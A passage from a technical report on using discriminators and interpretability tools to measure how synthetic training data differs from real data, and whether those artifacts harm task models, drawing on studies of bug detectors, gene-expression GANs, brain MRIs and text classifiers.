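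**Differences in difficulty.** A prompt that asks for glaring errors produces easy cases, which raises S→S and with it the transfer gap. Glaring errors are also rare in real summaries, so they raise the AUC. The two measures then rise together even if the task model does no worse on real cases. The definitions show how much difficulty contributes:

transfer gap − shortfall = (S→S − S→R) − (R→R − S→R) = S→S − R→R

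For version D, this difference is 13 points (95 − 82) of its 18-point gap. Developers can check for easy cases by testing the real-trained model on each synthetic set. If it scores much higher on one set than on the others, that set is probably easier.

Faults in the real test set can also distort the result. In *RTLReviewBench*, a benchmark discussed below, six supposedly buggy designs failed their tests only because of how the simulator worked. Those six made up half of the bugs that language models appeared to miss.

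### Correlations between kinds of human-written text

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried to predict how much accuracy a model loses on a new kind of text without labels for that text. They trained models on one source and tested them on another. For sentiment analysis, they used reviews from 23 sources (Yelp, IMDB and 21 Amazon product categories), which gave 506 combinations. For part-of-speech tagging, 8 sources gave 56 combinations.

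For each trained model, they calculated the loss as the accuracy on the model's own source minus the accuracy on a new one, which corresponds to the transfer gap. They fitted a straight line relating a measure of distance to this loss, then used the line to predict the loss on a source they had left out of the fit. The baseline always predicted the average loss. The table gives the mean prediction error in percentage points.

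| Predictor | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment, with source tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (baseline) | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Discriminator on the text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Discriminator on the task model's last layer | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Fall in the task model's calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |

The text-based discriminator halved the baseline's error for sentiment but did worse than the baseline for tagging, although Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures improved on the baseline. The tagging models lost similar amounts of accuracy on most sources, which left little variation to predict.

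The last column shows the results when every score is at its maximum. Elsahar and Gallé started each review with a tag that identified its source but had nothing to do with sentiment. The discriminator on the text then separated the sources perfectly in every combination, so its score no longer varied and predicted the loss no better than the average did. Placeholders such as "[NAME]" in discharge summaries could have the same effect.

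Elsahar and Gallé also applied the discriminator to the task model's last layer, to remove differences that don't matter for the task. This did not help against the tags when the task models were shallow. With deeper models the scores varied again, which they take as a sign that the higher layers had learned to ignore the tag. The task model's confidence was the most robust predictor. It requires no discriminator, only the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, rescaled to match how often it is right.

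Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Domain Divergences*, computing twelve measures of distance for 130 combinations of text sources. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on one source and correlated each measure with the model's loss on the others.

| Measure | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance (from a discriminator) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
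| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ. It needs no trained classifier, and it predicted the loss better than the discriminator in two of the three tasks. If the reported correlations are Pearson correlations, the discriminator's score accounts for 18% to 29% of the variation in the loss. Kashyap and colleagues call this score a reliable indicator, but recommend it only when there are enough examples to train the discriminator.

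The sentiment results also come from only five kinds of review, each of which appears in many combinations, so the combinations are not independent. Even if the roughly 20 sentiment combinations were independent, a correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.79. Kashyap and colleagues add that other differences between the datasets, such as the mix of labels, may have influenced the results.

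*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) clarifies how difficulty affects such correlations. It considers two losses that correspond to the transfer gap and the shortfall. The difference in difficulty between the two sources (S→S minus R→R) strongly predicted the transfer gap, while the divergence of word frequencies was better at predicting the shortfall. This fits the identity above, in which difficulty is part of the transfer gap but not of the shortfall. Elsahar and Gallé measured each loss against the model's accuracy on its own source, so their results may understate how well a discriminator would predict the shortfall.

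For image models too, the result depends on which outcome is predicted. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures in more than 42,000 experiments that adapted pretrained image models to new datasets. When both the images and the task changed, accuracy after adaptation tended to be higher for datasets that were further apart, perhaps because some of the more distant tasks were easier. The same distances were good predictors of how much the model had gained from pretraining. None of the distances came from a discriminator, but a discriminator-based distance could mislead in the same way in a study that pools easy and hard tasks.

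### Six generators of gene-activity data

The study with breast-cancer data, *Novel Knowledge-Guided Generative Methods for Synthetic Transcriptomic Data*, comes close to the design described above. It compares six GANs that generate the activity of 197 genes. Some of the GANs use known relations between the genes. For each GAN, the study reports how well a discriminator separates synthetic samples from real ones, and how well a task model trained on the synthetic samples identifies four tumour subtypes in real samples. It uses both a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network for each of these two roles.

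| Generator | Linear discriminator | Neural discriminator | Linear task model on real cases | Neural task model on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0.630 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| GM-GAN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| BioGAN | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| GR-GAN | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| MK-TGAN | 0.624 | 0.760 | 0.805 | 0.791 |

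The linear discriminator ranks the generators almost exactly in reverse order of the linear task model's accuracy. Allowing for the three-way tie at 1.000, the rank correlation is −0.94. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this negative would occur in 6 of 720 orderings, or 0.8%. This is fairly strong evidence for a sample of only six generators.

The neural discriminator separates five of the six generators' samples from real ones perfectly, so its scores only distinguish MK-TGAN from the rest. Among those five, the neural task model's accuracy still ranges from 0.630 to 0.730. Across all six, the rank correlation between the discriminator's scores and the neural task model's accuracy is −0.65, which chance would produce one time in six. The weaker discriminator was more useful for comparing generators, although the more powerful one is better for detecting whether synthetic samples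 differ from real ones.

Separability may have predicted accuracy here because both depend on how well a generator reproduces the relations between genes. The study also measures this directly, by comparing the correlations between pairs of genes in real and synthetic data. This score's rank correlation with the linear task model's accuracy is 0.94, the same size as the linear discriminator's. The discriminator therefore ranked these generators no better than a much simpler comparison did.

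The evidence also comes from a small sample. The real test set contains about 225 samples, and the discriminator was tested on only about a fifth of these, plus an equal number of synthetic ones. The six generators share most of their training setup, so the pattern may not hold for very different generators. The study also has no task model trained on real cases. This doesn't affect the rankings, but it means we can't tell whether even MK-TGAN's task model, at 0.805, falls far short of one trained on real data.

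### Bug detectors trained on injected bugs

The most detailed evidence of harm from synthetic cases comes from software, although He and colleagues did not measure separability in their study. The bug detector they tested, described at the start, lost more than half its recall on real bugs, and its precision fell to 3% because such bugs are rare.

A detector's precision can be low just because bugs are rare. In a later experiment, He and colleagues trained a detector for misused variables on injected bugs and tested it on 336 real bugs among 61,539 correct functions. Its recall was 35.4% and its precision 3.4%, so it found 119 bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, or 5.4% of them. If the test set had contained only 336 correct functions, the same rate would have produced about 18 false alarms and a precision of 87%.

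A discriminator trained and tested on matched numbers of buggy and correct programs can't detect this problem, because the matching removes the difference in how common each answer is. Developers have to find out the proportions in practice separately and calculate the resulting precision.

To improve the detectors, He and colleagues trained them in two phases. The first phase for misused variables used 147,409 functions with an injected bug and as many correct ones. The second used 626 real bugs, which they extracted from the history of changes on GitHub, and 118,888 correct functions. They split the real data by repository, so no repository contributed to both training and testing. They compared this method with four alternatives, for misused variables and for wrong operators, such as "<" in place of "<=":

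| Training | Variables: precision | Variables: recall | Operators: precision | Operators: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only, balanced | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only, at realistic rarity | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both sets mixed in a single phase | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Two phases, injected bugs in both | 35.6% | 6.2% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Two phases, real bugs in the second | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

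The last two rows isolate the effect of real bugs because both methods use the same number of bugs and the same rarity in the second phase. With real bugs, the detector found 46 of the 336 misused variables instead of 21, and raised fewer false alarms. For operators, it found 216 of 491 bugs instead of 29. The differences between injected and real bugs therefore greatly affected how many bugs the detector found, at least for operators.

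Comparing the first and fourth rows shows the effect of making bugs rare in training. Adding a second phase with rare injected bugs raised precision about tenfold for variables, but recall fell from 35.4% to 6.2%. The detector had mostly become less likely to report a bug, which is a different fault from having learned the wrong kind of bug.

Part of the gain for operators may come from coding habits in the real data. He and colleagues ran the final detectors on more than a thousand other GitHub repositories and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Of the operator warnings, 6 were bugs, 14 were false alarms and 80 concerned coding style, such as writing "== None" where Python's conventions recommend "is None". The detector had learned to flag these because developers had corrected them in the real training data. After He and colleagues filtered out the style warnings, 37 of another 100 were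 bugs. Of the 100 warnings about variables, 50 were bugs and 10 concerned style.

The study also tested bugs made by BugLab, a system in which one model learns to choose bugs that are hard for another model to detect. A graph neural network trained only on BugLab's bugs found 50.6% of the real misused variables, against 36.3% after training on random bugs, though precision was about 1% in both cases. He and colleagues had more than 1,300 real misused variables, enough to train a discriminator to test whether BugLab's bugs were also harder to tell from real ones. But two generators would have been too few to establish a correlation.

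#### Real bugs can be harder without any training on synthetic ones

A detector that does worse on real bugs than on injected ones hasn't necessarily learned artifacts, because real bugs may be harder to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides a way to judge this, because it tested twelve language models that had not been specially trained on injected bugs for the study. The models had to decide whether hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, were correct. For 42 designs, the benchmark had both a version with a real bug and a *mutant*, in which a program had changed a single operator.

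Across the twelve models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct designs at similar rates in both conditions (22% and 21%). A difference in difficulty can therefore produce a gap in miss rates between synthetic and real bugs even when no model has trained on the synthetic ones.

The gap in Mahmud's experiment is under 4 percentage points, while He and colleagues' detector lost more than half its recall. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain a loss of that size, although the programming languages, bugs and models all differ. Most of Mahmud's real bugs were also made by language models writing code, rather than by people. One reviewer model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for about half of all missed bugs in the full benchmark of 114 designs.

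### Cases where separability could not have predicted the outcome

The CIFAR-10 experiments by You and colleagues provide some of the clearest counterexamples to the idea that high separability predicts failure. The generated images were up to 98% separable from real ones, but training on them raised error on real images by only about one point. A developer who rejected the generated images because of the discriminator's score would have discarded a usable training set.

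A more basic limit is that a discriminator's balanced accuracy doesn't depend on which of the two sources the task model trains on, but the task model's drop in performance on the other source may. Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, trained image classifiers on real CIFAR-10 photographs and on images from two generators, LSGM and StyleGAN-XL.

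| Training images | Accuracy on real images | On LSGM images | On StyleGAN-XL images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.3% | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| LSGM | lower | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| StyleGAN-XL | lowest | 91.1% | 99.8% |

The classifier trained on real photographs performed well on generated images, and did better on StyleGAN-XL images than on real ones. Wang and colleagues report that classifiers trained on generated images lost accuracy drastically on real photographs, and that the one trained on StyleGAN-XL images did worse than the one trained on LSGM images. Transfer between the two generators was also asymmetric. The classifier trained on LSGM images scored 99.1% on StyleGAN-XL images, but the one trained on StyleGAN-XL images scored only 91.1% on LSGM images. Any discriminator would produce a single score for this pair of sources, which can't predict both results.

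Wang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to coverage. They think the generators rarely produce unusual combinations, such as a car in the sea, so the generated images resemble an easy subset of the real ones. As evidence, they report that classifiers learned the generated images faster, and that most generated images were very easy for a classifier trained on real photographs.

Their procedure may have contributed to this. LSGM doesn't produce images of a requested class, so Wang and colleagues labeled its images with an existing classifier and kept only those labeled with a probability above 0.8. They filtered the StyleGAN-XL images in the same way. This would remove unusual images even if the generators had produced them. But developers often filter generated cases like this, and the resulting gap in coverage affects the task model just as a gap left by the generator would.

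#### Brain scans that are hard to tell apart

Low separability doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) trained twelve GANs on a few hundred real scans each, with one GAN for each combination of diagnosis and viewing plane. He preprocessed real and synthetic scans the same way so that differences in cropping or brightness could not reveal the source. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then classified each scan as real or synthetic. It was right on 57.7% of the scans it could interpret (95% interval 54.5% to 60.9%).

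Noriega Cedeño added the synthetic scans to 4,896 real ones, trained three kinds of classifier, and tested them on 1,000 other real scans:

- A random forest that used features from a pretrained image network did not improve.
- A small convolutional network trained from scratch improved on average, but the gains were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.
- MobileViTV2, a larger pretrained network, gained 1.02 percentage points (95% interval 0.54 to 1.54) when he filtered the synthetic scans and added one for each real scan. That is about 10 more correct answers in 1,000.

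All three classifiers learned from scans made by the same generators, but some benefited more than others. Separability is a property of the data, so a single separability score can't explain differences between task models.

The 57.7% is also a poor measure of how far the real and synthetic scans differ, because GPT-5.5 had not been trained on labeled examples from the two sources. Another result in the study suggests that they differ considerably. Noriega Cedeño used features from an image network to estimate how much of the variety in the real scans each GAN reproduced, and the best GAN covered less than 9%. A judge that sees one scan at a time may find every synthetic scan plausible without detecting that most kinds of real scan are missing.

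Coverage did not predict the benefits well either. The GANs for glioma, a type of brain tumour, had the highest average coverage, but the classifiers improved most on other diagnoses, and most consistently on scans without a tumour. There were only four diagnoses, all with coverage below 9%, so there was little variation from which to detect a relationship.

#### Classifiers that reveal their training data

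In principle, a task model can pick up traces of the generator without losing accuracy on real cases. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that outsiders can often tell whether a text classifier was trained on text written by a language model. They studied classifiers of film reviews, news topics and spam, some trained only on real text and others partly or wholly on synthetic text.

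The simplest audit needs only the probabilities a classifier returns. The auditor first trains reference classifiers of both kinds, measures their average confidence in the correct answers, and picks the threshold that best separates the two kinds. The auditor then sends 200 texts to the classifier under investigation and checks which side of the threshold its average confidence falls on. The audits' accuracy averaged 86.8%.

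Wu and colleagues' explanation is that classifiers trained on synthetic text learn its distinctive patterns and how they relate to the answers, which makes them more confident on such text. The result is evidence that differences between the sources can affect the task model, which a discriminator's score alone can't show. But the audit measures confidence, not errors. Suppose one classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on synthetic reviews and another gives it 0.90. An auditor can tell the two apart, though both answer every review correctly. To show harm, the auditor would also have to compare their accuracy on the same real texts.

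## Finding the features that separate the sources

A high score shows that the real and synthetic cases differ, but not how. To learn how, developers have to identify the features the discriminator uses. These features are *candidates*, meaning they may be artifacts and need further testing.

An explanation of a discriminator can only cover patterns the discriminator has learned, so it helps to start with a strong one. Kapar and colleagues compared logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For each of eleven datasets, they made five synthetic copies with each of six generators, though one generator failed in some runs. Tuned XGBoost models were consistently the best at detecting synthetic rows.

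Kapar and colleagues then used TabSyn, a diffusion model for tables, to make ten synthetic copies of Adult, a US census dataset, and trained an XGBoost discriminator on each. The real data had 47,876 rows and 14 columns.

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* measures how much a discriminator depends on one feature. Developers shuffle that feature's values among the test cases to break its link to the source, then measure how much the discriminator's error rises.

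Suppose a classifier tells real from synthetic discharge summaries with 80% accuracy, relying only on whether they contain the spelling "milligrams". After this feature is shuffled among the summaries, half of those from each source have it, and accuracy falls to 50%. The feature's importance is the drop in accuracy, 30 percentage points.

In the Adult copies, the most important columns included age, weekly working hours, education level and *fnlwgt*, the number of people in the population that a row represents. A column with high importance may be realistic on its own but combine with other columns in unrealistic ways. For example, without mark A, the rule that compares mark B (the sentence about a checked dose) with the presence of an error is 70% accurate. Shuffling either feature lowers its accuracy to 50%, so each feature gets an importance of 20 points, although the discriminator is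 only 20 points above chance in total. Kapar and colleagues think this double counting explains why *fnlwgt* ranked higher by permutation than by Shapley values, a measure described below.

### Partial dependence

A *partial dependence plot* shows which values of a feature look synthetic. Developers set the feature to one value in every case, leave the other features unchanged, and average the discriminator's outputs, then repeat this for each value. Kapar and colleagues' discriminators output the probability that a row is real, so an average well below 0.5 means that a value looks synthetic, and an average well above 0.5 means that the generator produces it too rarely.

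For education level, the plot dipped between whole numbers. The real data contain only whole numbers, but TabSyn also generated fractions, which marked its rows as synthetic. The average was also low for levels below 4, which are rare among real people. Kapar and colleagues warn that a discriminator can be too sensitive to differences in numerical precision, which may not matter in practice.

The plot for occupation showed other faults. Protective services had an average near 1 because TabSyn produced too few rows with that occupation. Rows with an unknown occupation were about equally common in both sources, yet their average was near 0. TabSyn had probably combined this value with unrealistic values in other columns.

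Averaging can also hide a combination completely. In the running example without mark A, the best estimate of the probability that a summary is real is 0.36 if mark B and an error are both present or both absent, and 0.83 otherwise. The average is 0.60 whether mark B is set to "present" or "absent" in every summary, so the plot is flat. Plotting a separate *individual conditional expectation* curve for each summary shows that adding mark B lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.36 for summaries with an error and raises it from 0.36 to 0.83 for those without one.

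### Shapley values

*Shapley values* divide a single prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the discriminator's average output when only the features in the set S are known, and let p be the number of features. The contribution of feature j is

φ_j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

The weights make this an average over every order in which the features could become known. For a summary that contains both mark B and an error, the average output is 0.50 when neither feature is known. It stays at 0.50 when only one is known and falls to 0.36 when both are. The feature that becomes known second therefore accounts for the whole drop of 0.14. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each contributes −0.07 on average, and the two values add up to the full drop.

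To calculate v(S), developers have to fill in values for the unknown features. For *marginal* Shapley values, they draw these from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. For *conditional* Shapley values, they draw from values that plausibly occur with the known features, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

The choice between marginal and conditional values changed the explanation of one TabSyn row, a 17-year-old woman with education level 4, which means she left school after seventh or eighth grade. The discriminator gave the row a 0.036 probability of being real. The marginal values attributed this mostly to her age, while the conditional values divided it almost evenly between age and education. In the real data, only 0.7% of 17-year-olds have level 4, and people at that level are 49 years old on average. Kapar and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional explanation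 for this row. A developer who saw only the marginal values might have concluded that TabSyn generates 17-year-olds badly in general.

Averaging the absolute Shapley values over all rows ranks the features by overall importance, but a low-ranked feature can still strongly affect how individual rows are classified. Capital gains had little importance overall, yet they were the main reason the discriminator correctly classified a self-employed man of 47 as real.

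### Counterfactual edits

A *counterfactual* is a small edit to a case that changes the discriminator's label. Kapar and colleagues found four that made the 17-year-old look real:

| Edit | Education level | Age | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 4 | 17 | |
| 1 | 8 | 17 | |
| 2 | 7 | 18 | |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | Clerical job |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 25 working hours a week instead of 10 |

The edits confirm that the combination was at fault, since changing either age or education could repair it. All four edits also lowered fnlwgt, from 261,872.28 to a whole number between 191,784 and 215,990. Kapar and colleagues suggest that fnlwgt had to change to stay consistent with the other columns. But real fnlwgt values are whole numbers, so the decimals might also have contributed to the row being classified as synthetic. Rounding the original value and scoring the row again would test this.

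### Words and phrases

The simplest way to find candidates in text is to count, for each word or phrase, how many cases in each source contain it. If a of n synthetic cases and b of m real cases contain a phrase, then

log-odds ratio = ln(a/(n − a)) − ln(b/(m − b))

"Milligrams" occurs in 1,600 of the 2,000 synthetic summaries and 80 of the 400 real ones, so its log-odds ratio is ln 4 − ln 0.25 = 2.77. If a of n synthetic summaries and b of m real ones contain the word, the standard error is √(1/a + 1/(n − a) + 1/b + 1/(m − b)), which here is 0.14, so the ratio is about 20 standard errors from zero. Now suppose a phrase occurs in 10 synthetic summaries and no real ones. Adding 0.5 to every count, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a log-odds ratio of 1.44 with a standard error of 1.45, so the difference could easily be chance. Ranking phrases by the ratio divided by its standard error keeps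 such rare phrases from filling the top of the list. If developers test 20,000 phrases at the 5% level, though, about 1,000 will pass by chance, so they should recount the top-ranked phrases in new cases.

Mark B has a log-odds ratio of zero overall, but 2.2 among summaries with an error and −2.2 among those without, so developers should also count marks separately for each answer.

Developers can also train a logistic regression on word counts and read its weights, each of which takes the other words into account. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that "UK" was more common in human texts and "United Kingdom" in texts written by language models. A single word rarely identifies the source. For example, "constructive" counted strongly towards a language model, but it also appeared in a human text that the classifier labeled correctly.

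*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) used such weights to find words and phrases typical of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). A logistic regression on single words and word pairs identified which model had written a response with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Typical phrases included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

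### Stripping, shuffling and rewriting the text

Another approach is to remove one kind of information from all cases, retrain the classifier, and see how far its score falls. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify which chat model wrote a response, training it on 10,000 responses from each chat model and testing it on 1,000 more from each. They then altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each version. The same tests work for real and synthetic cases.

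| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation, formatting and extra spaces | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by a marker | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

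Removing punctuation and formatting lowered the classifier's score by only two points, although a classifier trained on formatting alone scored 73.1%. Wording and formatting evidently contain overlapping information about the source, so a classifier that loses one can use the other. Developers who only remove features may therefore overlook an important one, so they should also train a classifier on each feature alone.

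The accuracy with shuffled words shows that word choice is enough to identify most responses. It is harder to say why paraphrased responses remained so recognisable. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than the exact words, but a paraphrase can also preserve the length of a response, the order of its points and many of its words.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) altered responses from eight newer models more heavily. Their logistic regression, which combined four groups of features, identified the source model with 81.4% accuracy on the original text, where chance is 12.5%. Accuracy fell to 67.0% after they removed opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, and to 55.9% when a language model paraphrased the full text before those removals. The removals alone lowered the accuracy of a classifier on frozen embeddings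 from 66.0% to 50.9%, so embeddings that developers think of as capturing meaning also contain traces of formatting.

Models can inherit these habits through training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and another on responses from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier told the two copies' outputs apart with 98.9% accuracy. Both copies generate text, so this result doesn't show that a task model that only outputs an answer would use the same habits.

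A list of habits goes out of date when developers change the generator. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, found that style shifted between models from 2024 and 2026. Among the 2026 models alone, contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. Newer models are still easy to tell apart. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a classifier of political analyses reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.945 to 1.000 for each class, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

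### Differences proposed by a language model

Word counts miss features such as "ends with advice to the patient", which can take many wordings. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) describes a method for finding them:

1. Show a language model a small sample from each source and ask how they differ. Each proposed difference must be a statement that is true or false of a single text.
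2. Have a second model check every statement on a larger sample.

The paper used GPT-3 to make 60 proposals. If all 60 were false, about three would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance, so it is important to check proposals on cases that the proposing model has not seen. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) did this with held-out sentence pairs. The model that checks the proposals should not be told which source each text comes from.

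Comparing a model's reasons with the real data can show that they are wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) asked language models to label samples of 20 table rows as real or synthetic and to explain their verdicts. In the main comparison on one census dataset, Llama 3.1 8B labeled every sample synthetic. Its reasons included a few very high incomes and a large number of distinct categories, but the real data had these too. The models' average stated confidence was 82% to 99%, whether they were right or wrong.

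### Sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given word. Each number is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a mention of dogs. Another language model labels each feature after seeing passages that activate it. Developers can then run both sources through the original model and compare how often each feature is active.

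*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared sets of model responses in this way. One language model summarised the most promising features as hypotheses, and another checked them. On average, the method found larger differences than asking a language model to propose them, and it cost between one-eighth and one-half as much.

It can also find unusual combinations, which matters for patterns like mark B. The researchers added ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder features revealed the pairings. A language model that read the texts found the pairings only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

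*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the discriminator itself, which separated human peer reviews of machine-learning papers from generated ones almost perfectly. The table lists some of the discriminator's most influential features and the number of reviews that contained each.

| Feature | Human reviews | Generated reviews |
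|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used to give an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark | 45,779 | 30 |

Several of these features concern formatting. The double colons may come from a template in the generator's prompt. If so, they would be little evidence of how the model writes. A developer could check this by reading the prompt.

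### Repeated removal

A discriminator may rely on the easiest feature and learn little about the rest. In the running example, mark A alone gives 80% accuracy. The best rule that also uses mark B and the errors gives 81%, so a discriminator gains almost no accuracy by learning mark B until somebody removes mark A.

*Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020), a paper on Uber's systems, describes a loop for finding differences between training and test data. While a classifier's AUC stays above a threshold, the system removes its top-ranked features and retrains it. But deleting a column such as age also deletes everything useful in it. To look for artifacts, developers can instead *equalise* the feature, making it equally common in both sources and equally linked to the answer:

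1. Train a discriminator and find its strongest feature.
2. Equalise that feature in copies of both sources.
3. Train a new discriminator on the edited copies. Apply the same edit to the real-versus-real comparison and rerun it, because the edit may also remove differences between hospitals.
4. Repeat until the score is no longer clearly above the baseline.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented, and the discriminator receives the answer as an extra input):

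| Edit so far | Real versus synthetic | Real versus real | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 60% | Placeholders such as "[NAME]" |
| Same placeholders in both sources | 80% | 58% | "Milligrams" |
| "mg" in both sources | 70% | 57% | Mark B combined with errors |
| Sentences about checked doses deleted | 58% | 57% | None clear |

Both sources should go through the same edit. If a language model rewrites only the synthetic summaries, its writing patterns become a new difference between the sources. The final score should also come from test cases that were not used to choose the edits.

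After features are removed, as after a change of format, only a newly trained discriminator gives a meaningful score. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite generated texts in three rounds, each time removing the features that currently counted most towards "generated". Between 60% and 100% of the texts then passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% after a simple request to sound more human. The detectors stayed the same throughout, so the result shows that the features mattered to those detectors, but a newly trained one might still separate the rewritten texts from human ones.

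### Why a list of candidates can be wrong

Shuffling can make correlated features seem unimportant. If two columns contain the same information, the discriminator can still use one when the other is shuffled. Kapar and colleagues avoided one such case by deleting an education column that duplicated another. Another option is to shuffle related features as a group. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the discriminator's output on them may mean little. Drawing replacement values that fit the rest of the case reduces this problem. For plots, developers can use *accumulated local effects*, which measure how the output changes over small steps in a feature's value among similar cases.

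Explanations can change between runs. Across the ten Adult copies, the importance of most columns varied little, but that of occupation varied a lot. The real rows were the same each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether another sample of people would have produced the same ranking. With only 400 real summaries, developers should retrain the classifier on resampled patients and with different random seeds, and keep the candidates that recur in most runs. Sparse autoencoders add more variation because two trained on the same data can learn different features. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a training method intended to make these features more stable.

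A label can be broader than the feature it describes. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If the texts never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the label will probably just be "Tom", and the usual checks won't reveal the mistake. In an informal test, about half of their labels matched the features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

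Some differences between real and synthetic text become clear only over a long passage. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a language model labeled 97% of whole synthetic course reviews as synthetic, but only 37% of single sentences from them. It wrongly flagged about 15% of real reviews and 16% of real sentences. Joining real sentences into reviews that covered several topics raised the false-alarm rate only to 19%, so covering many topics did not explain the result. The paper attributes it to style that accumulates over a review. A simple edit can't remove such a style, but developers should still list it and record how well a classifier can separate the sources after everything else has been equalised.

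### The candidate table

Each candidate feature needs an edit that adds or removes it without changing the answer. Find-and-replace is best where it works, because a language model's rewrite can change other features. Dugan and colleagues asked a model to remove one feature at a time. In their best case, the targeted feature changed by 0.74 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.14. In their worst case, the targeted feature changed by 0.25 and the others by 0.22, so the edit was hardly specific to its target.

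After each edit, developers should check that the feature has changed, that the answer is still correct, and that the discriminator's output moves in the expected direction. They should count frequencies on cases that they did not use to find the candidates. For the running example, the finished table might look like this:

| Candidate | Synthetic | Real | Edit that adds it | Edit that removes it |
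|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder such as "[NAME]" | 0% | 98% | Replace names with placeholders | Replace placeholders with invented names |
| Dose written with "milligrams" | 80% | 20% | Change "mg" to "milligrams" | Change "milligrams" to "mg" |
| Sentence about a checked dose (mark B), in summaries with an error | 90% | 50% | Insert the sentence | Delete the sentence |
| The same sentence, in summaries without an error | 10% | 50% | Insert the sentence | Delete the sentence |
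| Tenfold overdose, as a share of all errors | 60% | 10% | Change another wrong dose to ten times the correct one | Change the overdose to a different wrong dose |
| Style with no clear description | Not countable | Not countable | Have the generator rewrite a real summary | Have another model rewrite both sources |

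## Checking whether an artifact predicts the answer

Some candidate artifacts may not affect what the task model learns. Artifacts linked to the answer are the most likely to do harm, but an ordinary discriminator can easily miss them because it receives no answers. Developers can give the discriminator the answers, or test how well the candidate artifacts alone predict the answer.

### Marks A and B compared

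In the running example, mark A is the spelling "milligrams", and mark B is a sentence saying that somebody checked the dose. A *pooled discriminator* trains on all summaries together, without their answers. If it labels every summary with mark A synthetic and the rest real, it correctly labels 80% of the summaries from each source. With mark B it does no better than chance, because half of the summaries from each source contain it.

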